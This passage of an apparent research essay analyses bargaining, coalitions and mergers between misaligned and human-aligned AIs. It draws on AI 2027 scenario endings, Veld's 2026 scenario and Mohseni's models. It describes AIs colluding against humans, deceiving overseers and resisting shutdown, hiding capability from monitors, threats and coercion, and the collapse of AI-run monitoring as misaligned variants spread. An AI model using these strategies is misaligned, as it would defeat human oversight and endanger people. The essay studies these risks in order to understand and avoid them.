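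Parties gain more from compromise when they share some goals. In an example from the same work, a million people each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everyone wants. If they all switch from copies to the shared good, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off. Switching helps only if enough parties do it. Suppose M1, M2 and H have equal resources and each values a shared good half as much as its private goal. If two of them switch to the shared good, each gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as from its private goal. If all three switch, each gets 1.5, so M1 and M2 would benefit from switching only if H joined them.

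Shared goals can also work against H. If M1 and M2 share a goal that H doesn't, they gain by pursuing it together, and H has no such project to offer them. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), which is about the cooperation between distant agents that Treutlein later modelled, Lukas Gloor expects that value systems would form such clusters around different common priorities. He also argues that including more partners does not always improve a compromise, because each one takes a share of the others' attention.

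Sharing a goal can tempt parties to cheat before they merge. Each would like the others to provide the shared good while it uses its resources for its private goal. Forethought notes that advanced technology might let a party alter itself so that it no longer valued the shared good. A merger would stop a party from holding back resources later, but M1 could still change its goal beforehand to get better terms.

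Agents with similar goals do not always make good partners. Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but disagree about which god to worship, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because a single act of worship cannot serve both gods. If H and a partly aligned AI both want to fill the universe with happy minds but disagree about which minds are happy, they compete for the same resources and may find no design that satisfies both. H might do better with an AI whose goal is less like its own. This weakens the expectation that partly aligned AIs would form a bloc.

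Agents with directly opposed goals, such as maximizing and minimizing the number of paperclips, can gain nothing from compromise except avoiding conflict. But few goals are opposed in every respect. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives the example of animal welfarists and deep ecologists, who disagree sharply about wild nature. Each group could expect a value of 50 from a struggle for control, but a compromise gives each 60.

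### Are human values easy to combine with others?

Most people are risk-averse, so they will accept a smaller share in a safe deal. Suppose M1 and H divide one unit of resources and get nothing if they disagree. If M1 values resources linearly and H values them by their square root, the Nash solution gives M1 two thirds and H one third. If both valued them linearly, each would get half. M1 would therefore rather bargain with a risk-averse H than with another AI like itself.

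The effect can reverse when the agreement itself is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that a more risk-averse player can get better terms if a deal might leave that player worse off than no deal. A merger carries this risk because the joint agent might not serve H's humans at all. But H doesn't benefit from this if the others would rather exclude it than offer better terms. In the earlier example with 100 units, H had 20 units alone and could get at most 22 in an agreement. If there is a 5% chance that the merger leaves H with nothing, a risk-neutral H would need about 21.1 units to join. An H with square-root returns would need about 22.2, which is more than it could get, so it would stay out.

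H's attachment to Earth can make it an easy partner, since most other parties would not care which planet they gave up. Forethought imagines one group turning the Milky Way into the kind of utopia most people would recognise while another takes every other galaxy it can reach, so that both get nearly everything they want. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* estimates that leaving Earth its sunlight would take about 4.5 ten-billionths of a superintelligence's income. The essay argues that a superintelligence would still refuse, just as a billionaire does not give a stranger $77 because he can afford it. That argument assumes that nothing is offered in return. If H has resources to trade, asking for so little is an advantage.

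Granting the request means giving up much more if humans want to keep the Sun as well. Jessica Taylor points out in *On Eating the Sun* (2025) that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. An AI in a hurry to build computers would want that mass. One reader replied that most people would probably want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies, and that a humanity still in charge should not and probably would not dismantle the Sun. How much this reduces H's value as a partner depends on how patient M1 and M2 are, because an AI that doesn't mind waiting loses little by leaving one star alone.

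Human wants may also become harder to satisfy over time. Forethought observes that many people now value extra resources less the more they have, so a bargain made today could give them most of what they want using few resources. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may be linear, meaning that each extra unit of resources is worth as much to them as the last. Long reflection with superintelligent advisers might also lead more people to adopt linear values. H would then have a reason to bargain early, before its humans became as hard to satisfy as a paperclip maximiser.

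Suppose H will join only if M1 and M2 stop running programs that suffer. In the 100-unit example, M1 and M2 can get 78 units without H and at most 80 with it, so they would exclude H if they would lose more than 2 units, or 2.5% of those 80, by meeting its condition. If suffering were only a by-product of their work, they might lose less than that by avoiding it, and H would get something it valued highly while the others gave up little. Tomasik expects people who mainly want to reduce suffering to gain from compromises for this kind of reason. If M1's goal itself required suffering, no such bargain would be possible.

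Yudkowsky's science-fiction story about three civilisations illustrates this problem. In the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, humans face aliens who eat their own children and other aliens who want to rid everyone of pain and would change humans so that they could not feel it. One reader objected that this change would remove the basis of moral action. A party that cares about how others live may insist on changes that those others cannot accept, even if there are plenty of resources for everyone.

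Caring about suffering also makes H vulnerable to threats. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who does not care about animals and can threaten to mistreat them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Treutlein shows how such a threat can affect a bargain. Two parties get 3 each with no bargain and no threats, but one of them can take an action that lowers its own payoff by 1 and the other's by 6. If that threat sets the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the threatening party 4.75 and the threatened party 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would have had without the bargain or the threat.

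Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion. H could try to commit to ignoring threats, but M1 might still carry some out. Forethought warns that on many moral views, bad outcomes weigh more heavily than good ones, so even a small share of resources spent carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value.

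## Three scenario endings from the AI Futures Project

Formal models leave out most of what would surround a real bargain between AIs, such as governments, weapons and the months it takes to replace computer chips. Three scenario endings from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, include these details. Two are in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. The third is in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which Steven Veld wrote as a fellow of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers.

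The three endings are worked thought experiments, in which the forecasters chose each event because it seemed to them a plausible next step. *AI 2027* compares guessing the strategy of AIs smarter than any human to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. An ending in which two AIs merge therefore shows how a merger might work and that some careful forecasters find it plausible, but it is little evidence of how likely a merger is.

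In all three endings, rival AIs avoid a war by designing a new AI together, called Consensus-1.

| | Race ending (*AI 2027*) | Slowdown ending (*AI 2027*) | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AIs | Agent-5 (US), DeepCent-2 (China) | DeepCent-2 (China) | Agent-4 (originally US), Deep-2 (China) |
| Human-aligned AI | none | Safer-4 (US) | Elara-3 (US) |
| What Consensus-1 serves | a compromise between the AIs' goals | a treaty that divides up space | a treaty that divides up space |
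| Human-aligned AI's share of space | none | most | 25% |
| Outcome for humans | nearly all die | they keep Earth, under US dominance | they keep Earth, under US dominance |

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

Both endings of *AI 2027* start in late 2027, when OpenBrain, the leading American company, must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that some of the company's safety researchers suspect of working against them.

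In the race ending, two misaligned AIs merge. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The leading Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, and it recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two have somewhat different goals, but in 2028 they agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, though the American and Chinese governments believe it will serve both countries. In 2030 it kills almost everyone.

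This is the kind of merger Dai described in 2008, between two misaligned AIs (M1 and M2). This ending has no human-aligned AI (H), so it provides no evidence about whether the two would have let one join.

An appendix divides the merger into two tasks. First, the AIs must build a successor that reliably carries out their compromise. The forecasters expect this to be easy once somebody has solved alignment for superintelligence, because an AI that can follow a company's specification can also follow a treaty. Second, the AIs must replace themselves with the successor, which is harder because each has to check that the other is doing so. The forecasters argue that gradual replacement removes the need for trust. If one side breaks the deal when 30% of the chips are running the new AI, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's.

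If the two sides have one unit of computing power each, and computing power decides fights, the side that breaks the deal at that point has 0.7 units against 1.3. If the sides start out unequal, the weaker one gets less protection. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. If both sides replaced their chips at the same rate, OpenBrain's AI could win a fight at any time until 40% of the chips were running the new AI, when its remaining 3 units would face 3 others. The stronger side could solve this by converting 40% of its chips before the weaker side converted any. It would risk little, because the converted chips would also defend it if the weaker side broke the deal.

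In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and eventually builds Safer-4, a superintelligence aligned with its American overseers. DeepCent-2 admits to Safer-4, without the Chinese government's knowledge, that it is misaligned. It cares nothing for China and wants to gather resources and pursue research tasks forever. Because Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, Safer-4 gets the rights to most of space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In exchange for a few per cent more, DeepCent-2 also lets Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with one loyal to the United States. Both countries sign a peace treaty that serves as a decoy, since the system that enforces it also enforces the secret deal. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only about the decoy.

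In this ending, the human-aligned AI (H) forms a coalition with China's misaligned AI (M1) that excludes the humans M1 was supposed to serve. China's leaders have armies and factories, but their AI controls enough of these to betray the leaders to the other side. A human-aligned AI in a coalition therefore protects only the humans it works for, and it may use its position against others.

Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 keep separate goals, so Safer-4 doesn't have to merge with an AI that humans cannot correct. But the difficulty Dai saw for corrigible AIs reappears with Consensus-1. Its duty to enforce the treaty overrides any later orders or retraining, because otherwise it could not reassure DeepCent-2. The Americans therefore give up the power to correct the AI that will run on most of their chips.

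### Would an AI trust a much stronger partner?

In a response to *AI 2027*, LessWrong writer Gatlen argues that the deal in the race ending is implausible because the two AIs are so unequal. Gatlen accepts that both might gain from a deal but doubts that they could carry it out. When progress is fast, a lead of a few months could make Agent-5 far more intelligent than DeepCent-2, which then couldn't tell whether Agent-5 was being honest about its design for their successor. Economists call this a lemons problem, after used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") and so won't pay full price for any. DeepCent-2 would want compensation for the risk, perhaps more than Agent-5 would give.

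The AIs would also have to combine values that are spread throughout their networks. Gatlen's intuitive estimate is a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values accurately. In the meantime, humans might become suspicious or a stronger AI might appear. *AI 2027* partly addresses this, because Agent-4 learns to understand its own network and rewrites much of it as readable code when it builds Agent-5. Gatlen doubts that an AI could solve such problems so quickly.

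Gatlen suggests a lottery might be simpler. Suppose a fight has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. They could instead agree to a lottery that Agent-5 has an 80% chance of winning and DeepCent-2 a 20% chance, with the loser deleted. This would double each one's chance of survival. But the loser would have to let the winner delete it, and no stronger third party could force it to.

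These figures suggest that the weaker AI might accept a lottery even if it had serious doubts about the stronger AI's honesty. DeepCent-2 has a 10% chance of winning a fight and a 20% chance of winning an honest lottery, so it should take part unless it thinks Agent-5 is more likely than not to cheat. Agent-5 could offer it up to a 60% chance and still do no worse than in a fight. At 60%, DeepCent-2 should accept even if it saw an 80% chance that Agent-5 would cheat and leave it with nothing. This depends on the high risk that a fight would destroy both AIs. If a fight always left one winner, with odds of four to one, neither AI would gain by choosing the lottery, and any suspicion of cheating would end the deal.

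Gatlen also points out that a less intelligent AI can still do great harm, for example by persuading China to bomb American data centres. A gap in intelligence is therefore a bigger obstacle to verifying a deal than to wanting one.

### How Agent-4 and Deep-2 combine

The 2026 scenario changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027*: several American companies are close to the lead, and Agent-4 resists its shutdown. A copy of Agent-4 reaches DeepCent, where the company's own misaligned AI, Deep-1, examines it. Deep-1 has access to computing power, and Agent-4 has better algorithms. Veld likens their combination to a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout DeepCent's operations. Deep-1 improves so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

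Veld's reason for the merger is that each AI would otherwise probably end up powerless against the United States. Each would like to cooperate until it could seize power alone, and then betray the other. Neither reaches that point, so cooperation stays worthwhile for both.

This is looser than a merger in Dai's sense, because the two AIs keep their own goals and later bargain for separate shares. Nobody has to extract or combine their values, so some of Gatlen's obstacles don't arise. Agent-4 is more capable, but Deep-1 controls the hardware it runs on, so they are more evenly matched than Agent-5 and DeepCent-2.

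But the arrangement lasts only as long as Agent-4 and Deep-2 need each other. Once Deep-2 has Agent-4's algorithms, Agent-4 can't take them back. DeepCent soon freezes its copies of Agent-4, partly because Deep-2 is now nearly as capable. Agent-4 is still useful as an ally because it has copies elsewhere, and more than a dozen governments begin to use it.

Shared ancestry may also make it easier for Agent-4 and Deep-1 to cooperate. Both descend from Agent-2, whose stolen weights China used to build Deep-1. Drexler's conditions for collusion include a shared history, although Veld doesn't mention this as a reason.

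The human side consolidates too. Elaris Labs, which makes Elara-3, absorbs a rival company, NeuroMorph, and gives NeuroMorph's shareholders a 40% stake. The companies choose Elara-3 as their only flagship model and leave out NeuroMorph's AI, Neuro-3, which may or may not be aligned. Here the humans form the bloc and keep only the AI they trust most, whereas some commentators expect partly aligned AIs to find each other and form a bloc themselves.

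### What alignment adds and what it costs

Veld names two advantages of aligned AIs. One is that the truth helps their case. When the US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other's alignment, Elara-3 only needs to reveal the facts, while Agent-4 has to maintain a false story. Agent-4 makes the results ambiguous to human scientists, but the White House decides that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and shuts it down.

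The aligned AIs' other advantage is human support, provided that humans correctly identify them. The US government transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which lets Elara-3 catch up with and then pass its rivals.

Misaligned AIs have the advantage wherever causing harm is easier than preventing it. Current alignment training teaches AIs to be harmless, but a misaligned AI may find harm useful. It can also break laws and act immediately, while an aligned AI may need human permission and may not get it.

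The same traits affect how attractive each AI is as a partner. An honest AI's promises should be easier to trust, but the government Elara-3 works for could order it to break them. Human support gives Elara-3 most of its resources, but also means that humans have to approve any deal. A misaligned AI's readiness to do harm gives it leverage, because others will make concessions to avoid the damage, but adds nothing to what a coalition can build.

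### The settlement and its enforcer

By late November 2027 in the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at 10%, and they expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves. In December, after the United States avoids a wider war that would have helped them, they offer to let Elara-3 do as it likes with Earth. Deep-2 would get 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would manage the other 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the talks to the White House, which accepts the offer.

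Agent-4 and Deep-2 know they are asking for more than is "fair", since they would probably lose a war. Veld says they can get it because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and is as risk-averse as the humans it represents. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to risk-neutral. They expect to become irrelevant if they merely survive, and the prize for winning is so large that they would risk destruction for it. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of China's government, which is far stronger than any government that uses Agent-4.

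Mutual dependence cannot sustain this agreement because Elara-3 may soon become superintelligent and easily defeat the other two. They might also acquire decisive weapons, although Veld considers this less likely. This is the commitment problem that Powell describes.

The AIs therefore design Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, but they need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Until then, the treaty relies on crude measures that inspectors can check. Countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Veld compares Consensus-1 to a government, whose rule people accept so that their neighbours can't rob them. The AIs trust it because they designed it, though even they are not entirely sure they succeeded in building the agreement into its goals.

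The enforcer also fixes the shares at a time that suits Agent-4 and Deep-2. If peace could have lasted without a deal, Elara-3 would have been in a better position a few months later.

### Is a quarter of space enough?

Agent-4 and Deep-2 have a 10% chance of winning but receive 75% of space. If space had been divided in proportion to each side's chance of winning, Elara-3 would have received 90%. In the slowdown ending, however, where the human-aligned AI is also the stronger party, it gets most of space.

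Suppose first that war does no damage, so Elara-3 has a 90% chance of getting everything and a 10% chance of getting nothing. Let its utility from a share x be x^r, where a smaller r means it is more risk-averse. It prefers a guaranteed 25% share to war if 0.25^r > 0.9, so r must be below ln 0.9 / ln 0.25, or about 0.076.

| r | Smallest sure share as good as a 90% chance of everything |
|---|---|
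| 1 (linear) | 90% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 81% |
| 0.25 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 35% |
| 0.076 | 25% |

An AI with r = 0.076 would give up half the universe to avoid a slightly more than 5% chance of losing all of it. Some people may feel that way about distant galaxies because they can't think of a use for a second one. But those people would hardly miss the rest of space, whereas Veld ends the scenario by describing humanity as permanently shut out of three quarters of its potential.

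The harm a war would do is a better explanation. If Elara-3 has square-root utility, a sure 25% is worth 0.5 to it, compared with 0.9 for a harmless war. It should accept the deal if war would destroy at least 44% of the value of winning, or at least 72% if its utility is linear. A war fought with biological and perhaps nuclear weapons could easily be that bad for an AI that cares about people alive now.

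Keeping Earth also matters, because it isn't counted in the 25%. If Elara-3's humans put more than 80% of the weight on Earth and have square-root utility for the rest of space, they should prefer the deal even to a war that does no damage.

These calculations show why Elara-3 might accept 25%, but not why it couldn't get more. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would get only 10% on average by fighting, so they would gain from a deal that gave them far less than 75%. Suppose that Elara-3 has square-root utility, the other two have linear utility, and war would destroy half the value of winning for Elara-3 but none of it for them. The Nash bargaining solution then gives Elara-3 about 52%. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 count as two separate parties, which increases their weight, Elara-3 gets about 41%. Even then, its share would fall to 25% only if war destroyed about four fifths of the value it would get from winning.

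Elara-3 may also be a poor bargainer because it gives in to threats. It tells the US government that ignoring such threats might normally be rational, but that Agent-4 and Deep-2 don't fear retaliation as humans do, and that refusing them could be disastrous if their threat is real. AIs that know Elara-3 will reason this way have an incentive to make threats.

### Could Elara-3 and Deep-2 leave Agent-4 out?

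Under the deal, Elara-3 and Deep-2 together receive 75%. If they could defeat Agent-4 with little loss and make a binding agreement on a new split, they could take 40% and 60% respectively, and both would gain. Three groups might be able to block the deal.

| Group | Joint share under the deal | What would let the group block it |
|---|---|---|
| Elara-3 alone | 25% | expecting more from a war than from the deal |
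| Elara-3 and Deep-2 | 75% | defeating Agent-4 at a cost below 25% of everything |
| Elara-3 and Agent-4 | 50% | defeating Deep-2 at a cost below 50% of everything |

Agent-4 and Deep-2 have no reason to break away together, since they expect only 10% from fighting. For the deal to be in the core, Elara-3 and Deep-2 must lose at least as much by defeating Agent-4 as the 25% that Agent-4 receives. Consensus-1 can work without Agent-4's consent because the United States and China have most of the world's AI chips, so Agent-4 gets its share in return for not doing damage.

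In the scenario, Elara-3 never makes Deep-2 a separate offer, and Veld doesn't discuss the possibility. An aligned AI and a misaligned Chinese AI do make such a bargain in the slowdown ending, so the idea would not be new to the forecasters. The scenario's events suggest several reasons such an offer might fail here.

Agent-4 would be hard and dangerous to defeat. By December it has copies in many countries and access to weapons, so an attack on it might set off the war that Elara-3 wants to avoid. Deep-2 doesn't care about human deaths, but it would still lose if the attack failed. If failure left it with nothing, it would need at least an 83% chance of success to prefer trying for 60% over keeping the 50% it already has.

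If risk aversion explains why Elara-3 accepts the deal, it also helps explain why Agent-4 keeps its place, because it makes Elara-3 reluctant to attack. At r = 0.076, the value at which Elara-3 would just accept 25% rather than fight a harmless war, it would need a chance of success above 96% to try for 40%. With square-root utility, it would need only 79%, but it would also have more reason to refuse the original deal.

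Deep-2 would also have to consider what Elara-3 would do next. Elara-3 is already the stronger of the two, and without Agent-4, Deep-2 would face it alone. The pair would not be self-enforcing in the sense of Acemoglu and colleagues. Elara-3's honesty might reassure Deep-2, but Elara-3's government could still change its mind.

A version of Consensus-1 that served only Elara-3 and Deep-2 could reassure Deep-2 if it existed before the attack. The same chips could run either version, but they take nearly a year to produce. During that time, Elara-3 and Deep-2 would have to hide their plan from Agent-4, which could otherwise make Deep-2 a better offer or attack. Agent-4 is therefore in most danger after the treaty is signed and before Consensus-1 runs on most chips, and a longer delay gives the others more chances to bargain without it.

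### Doubts about the deal

In remarks published with the AI Futures Project scenario, Kokotajlo calls its sequence of crisis and treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. He still takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises, where people play governments, companies and AIs. He also thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out. The 10% estimate makes the first alternative especially hard to dismiss.

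Veld thinks the deal could plausibly break down, and chose to have it hold largely because that was easier to model. Veld also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. Consensus-1 came from *AI 2027*, and Veld is unsure whether reusing it reflects a lack of imagination or something real about such bargains. Its appearance in all three endings is therefore weak evidence that AIs would choose this kind of enforcer.

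A reader of the AI Futures Project blog makes the most useful criticism of the settlement. To get good terms, Agent-4 and Deep-2 must convince Elara-3 that they have the weapons they claim, but they have been trying to hide those weapons. Elara-3 should discount the threat and offer less if they reveal too little, but revealing too much would help it prepare a defence. The same reader asks why other countries would sign a treaty without knowing about Consensus-1, and whether they would be suspicious when the United States gave up its lead.

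Another reader doubts that the humans would remain in charge. As Consensus-1 managed more of the world's affairs, its overseers could approve its decisions but not check them. This would be a problem even if Consensus-1 kept to the treaty, because humans would depend on Elara-3 to tell them whether it had.

In comments on LessWrong's copy of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, one reader asks what it would mean for an AI to own a quarter of space. A reply defines ownership as the ability to direct how resources are used and to deter others from taking them. Consensus-1 would provide the deterrence, using a robotic police force to hold Agent-4 to its 25% and Deep-2 to its 50%. By this definition, the shares are secure only as long as Consensus-1 stays loyal to the treaty, and Elara-3 would have no other enforcer if its design were flawed.

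The forecasters don't recommend either ending of *AI 2027*, and they say the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They recommend the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, where the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the group wants the two countries to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Under that plan, governments would negotiate before any AI was strong enough to demand a share of space.

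## When humans have nothing to offer: Mohseni's bargaining model

In the 2026 scenario, humans get a quarter of space because Elara-3 is strong enough to bargain for them. Aydin Mohseni works out what humans could expect if they had to bargain for themselves with far more capable AIs.

Mohseni challenges the hope for mutualism, which in biology means a relationship that benefits both partners. The hope is that AIs will keep needing human labour and institutions, so cooperation will stay good for humans whatever the AIs care about. Mohseni counts a relationship as mutualism only if each side does better than it would have done without the other. For humans, that means doing better than before AI, not just better than at the disagreement point.

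### What an uncaring AI would leave to humans

The model divides one unit of resources between humans and an AI. If humans get a share x, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productively humans can use resources. Before AI, humans have all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI technology raises s to 10, a tenth of the resources gives them the same payoff.

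| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b_H | the human payoff before AI, 0.632 |
| x_h | the share of resources that gives humans that payoff once AI exists |
| κ | the AI's capability: its output per unit of resources |
| θ | the AI's independence: the fraction of its output it could produce without humans |
| γ | the cost humans can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the AI's maximum output |
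| α | the AI's care: the weight it puts on the human payoff, with 1 − α on its own output |

Suppose the AI does not care about humans at all. If it leaves them a share x and they cooperate, it produces κ(1 − x). If bargaining fails, it has all the resources but no human help, and conflict also reduces its payoff, so it gets κ(θ − γ). It prefers the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ + γ. Humans need a share of at least x_h to be as well off as before, so they can stay that well off only if x_h is less than 1 − θ + γ.

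For example, if x_h is 0.1 and the AI would lose 30% of its output without humans, it is still better off keeping them and leaving them enough. If it would lose only 5%, humans must also be able to inflict a further loss of more than 5%.

Capability cancels out of the condition, but it affects γ. If humans could destroy 5 units of output, that would be half of what an AI with κ = 10 can produce, but only 5% of what an AI with κ = 100 can. If the more capable AI needed nothing from humans, it would rather fight than leave them a tenth of the resources. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AIs become more independent as they become more capable, and that the damage humans can do grows more slowly than AI capability. One of the paper's precedents is the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

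Even an AI that depends completely on humans may leave them worse off. Suppose the AI has all the bargaining power and can keep humans working by giving them 5% of the resources. With s = 10, their payoff is 0.39, below 0.632, but they accept if they would lose half of what they had before in a breakdown. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62% of them, but without any care the parties reached one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

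### How much care would be enough?

Once the AI is fully independent and humans cannot make it worse off, only its care for them can keep them at their old level. Leaving them x_h reduces the AI's own output by κx_h and gives humans b_H. The AI weights that loss by 1 − α and that gain by α, so it leaves them x_h only if α is at least κx_h / (κx_h + b_H). With x_h = 0.1 and b_H = 0.632, the minimum α is about 0.61 at κ = 10 and 0.94 at κ = 100.

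This is a lower bound. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it gives humans more resources only as long as the last unit adds more to the AI's payoff when humans have it than when the AI keeps it. The care required is then 0.73 at κ = 10 and 0.96 at κ = 100.

These figures mean nothing on their own because they depend on the units of the two payoffs. Counting the AI's output in thousands of paperclips instead of single paperclips would change κ from 100 to 0.1 and lower the bound from 0.94 to under 0.02, even though the AI would be the same. In any fixed units, however, the required care approaches 1 as κx_h grows.

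That trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. The premise is that as the AI becomes more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to that unit's value to humans at x_h.

Humans who foresee this could halt AI development while they still have leverage, even if continuing could benefit both sides. In one two-period example, they halted wastefully in 65% of the later situations Mohseni considered when the AI did not care about them, but in 86% when its level of care, α, was 0.8. A moderately caring AI gives humans a better deal today, so they have more to lose by continuing. The wasteful halting stopped once α passed about 0.995. A binding promise about later shares would also have prevented it.

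### Rivals that bid for human partners

In Mohseni's model, competition between AIs helps humans up to a point. Suppose two AIs want to work with humans, who can work with only one of them. The winner gets κ(1 − x) and the loser gets κθ. Each AI is willing to raise its offer, x, until these are equal, at x = 1 − θ. Humans then get all the value their cooperation adds, but that value goes to zero as the AIs stop needing them, however many AIs are bidding.

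Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. In that model, each superintelligence can take whatever it likes from the humans in its own territory, but those humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory. Suppose taking everything yields 10 this year and 2 in each later year, because people move production away, while taking a moderate amount yields 6 every year. The AI takes the moderate amount if it values next year's output at least half as much as this year's.

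The two results are compatible. Thompson shows when an AI would leave humans enough to keep producing, which may be much less than they had before AI. Thompson assumes that human output would still be worth taking, because an AI's computing power is better used on harder problems. Mohseni answers such arguments by saying that comparative advantage shows only that θ is below 1. If humans add 2% to an AI's output but need 10% of the resources, an AI that doesn't care about them won't keep them at their pre-AI level.

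A merger of M1 and M2 would end the bidding. Suppose θ is 0.5, s is 10, and an AI must give humans 5% of the resources to keep them working. Two rivals would bid the human share up to 50%, giving humans a payoff of 0.99. A merged agent with all the bargaining power would give them 5%, for a payoff of 0.39. Thompson says humans could lose their exit option if AIs collude, but argues that a patient monopolist would still tax humans rather than take everything they have, since it would in effect own everything they made later.

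### Care as a public good

If several AIs care about humans, each benefits when another gives humans something, so each would rather let the others give. Mohseni proves that in equilibrium an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. If AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, the AIs that care least grow fastest. Mohseni concludes that if even one AI with resources cares less than the required amount, the human share eventually falls to x_h or below, so a single well-aligned AI is not enough.

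Mohseni presents this as a reply to *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025). Their simple model, however, assumes many superintelligences rather than a single AI. Some fraction of them is aligned, and because the AIs bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones secure roughly that fraction of the resources for humanity. An earlier draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein uses 10% as its example. A risk-averse person would prefer a sure tenth of everything to a 10% chance that a single dominant AI is aligned. With square-root utility, the sure tenth is worth 0.32 and the gamble 0.1.

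Cappelen and colleagues also give three reasons why this may fail: the AIs may fight, the misaligned ones may find it easy to destroy humanity even when aligned ones exist, and the aligned ones may be less capable and so bargain badly. They conclude that it is hard to say whether many superintelligences would be better for humans than one. Mohseni's theorem adds a fourth reason, that the aligned AIs' share may shrink over time even if everyone bargains peacefully.

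How fast the aligned AIs' share of resources shrinks depends on how much they give away. In Mohseni's model, AIs choose their gifts one period at a time, so a perfectly aligned AI gives its humans all its output and never grows. A far-sighted H would give its humans what they needed and invest the rest for them. The table applies Mohseni's growth rule to an H that starts with half of all resources and an M1 that gives nothing.

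| What H gives humans each period | Growth in total resources before H's share falls from 50% to 10% |
|---|---|
| all its output | 5-fold |
| 10% of total output | about 200-fold |
| 1% of total output | about 10²⁵-fold |

The theorem is correct for all three cases, but in the last one the eventual outcome may be too far off to matter. Mohseni's conclusion is therefore strongest if humans need a substantial part of each period's output, or if H does not invest on their behalf.

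The philosopher Leonard Dung, to whom Cappelen and colleagues were replying, had pointed out that humans might survive among many misaligned AIs that did not coordinate much, because if one tried to take control, the others might stop it. A merger of these AIs would remove that protection.

### When misaligned variants take over

People copy, modify and retire AI systems, so variants that keep more resources may replace those that keep fewer. Suppose an aligned variant leaves humans a share x_a of its resources and a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and, when they do, take away a fraction σ of its resources. The aligned variant keeps a share 1 − x_a of its resources, and the misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants therefore spread whenever the expected sanction, σq, is less than x_a.

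If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. If q₀ is the chance of detection when every monitor is aligned and z is the misaligned fraction, the chance of detection is q₀(1 − z), and the tipping point is z = 1 − x_a/(σq₀).

With x_a = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and q₀ = 0.9, the tipping point is about 78% misaligned. When 70% of the population is misaligned, the expected sanction is 13.5%, so misaligned variants keep 86.5%. Aligned variants keep 90%, so the misaligned ones die out. When 80% is misaligned, the expected sanction is 9%, so misaligned variants keep 91% and take over.

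| Share that aligned variants give humans | Expected sanction when all monitors are aligned | Misaligned variants take over above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 89% |
| 10% | 45% | 78% |
| 30% | 45% | 33% |
| 10% | 15% | 33% |
| 10% | less than 10% | any level |

Aligned AIs become easier to displace the more they give humans. Monitors from outside the population would remove the tipping point, because their chance of detecting a misaligned variant would not depend on how many such variants there were.

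Detection may still get harder as AIs improve. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, then under some further conditions every such AI hides its capability, aligned or not. An aligned AI has a reason to hide because it would also lose by being halted. Mohseni also simulated a transition in which capability rises a thousandfold. The average human payoff fell below its old level three quarters of the way through when the mix of AI variants was fixed, and 29% of the way through when selection among variants was fast.

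These results assume that whatever an AI keeps helps it spread. Developers and customers can select for other qualities, and Mohseni counts their rejection of a misaligned system as a sanction. A merger that included H would also stop this kind of selection among its members, since they would no longer grow separately. H would then do better to merge before M1 and M2 outgrow it.

### If H is itself powerful

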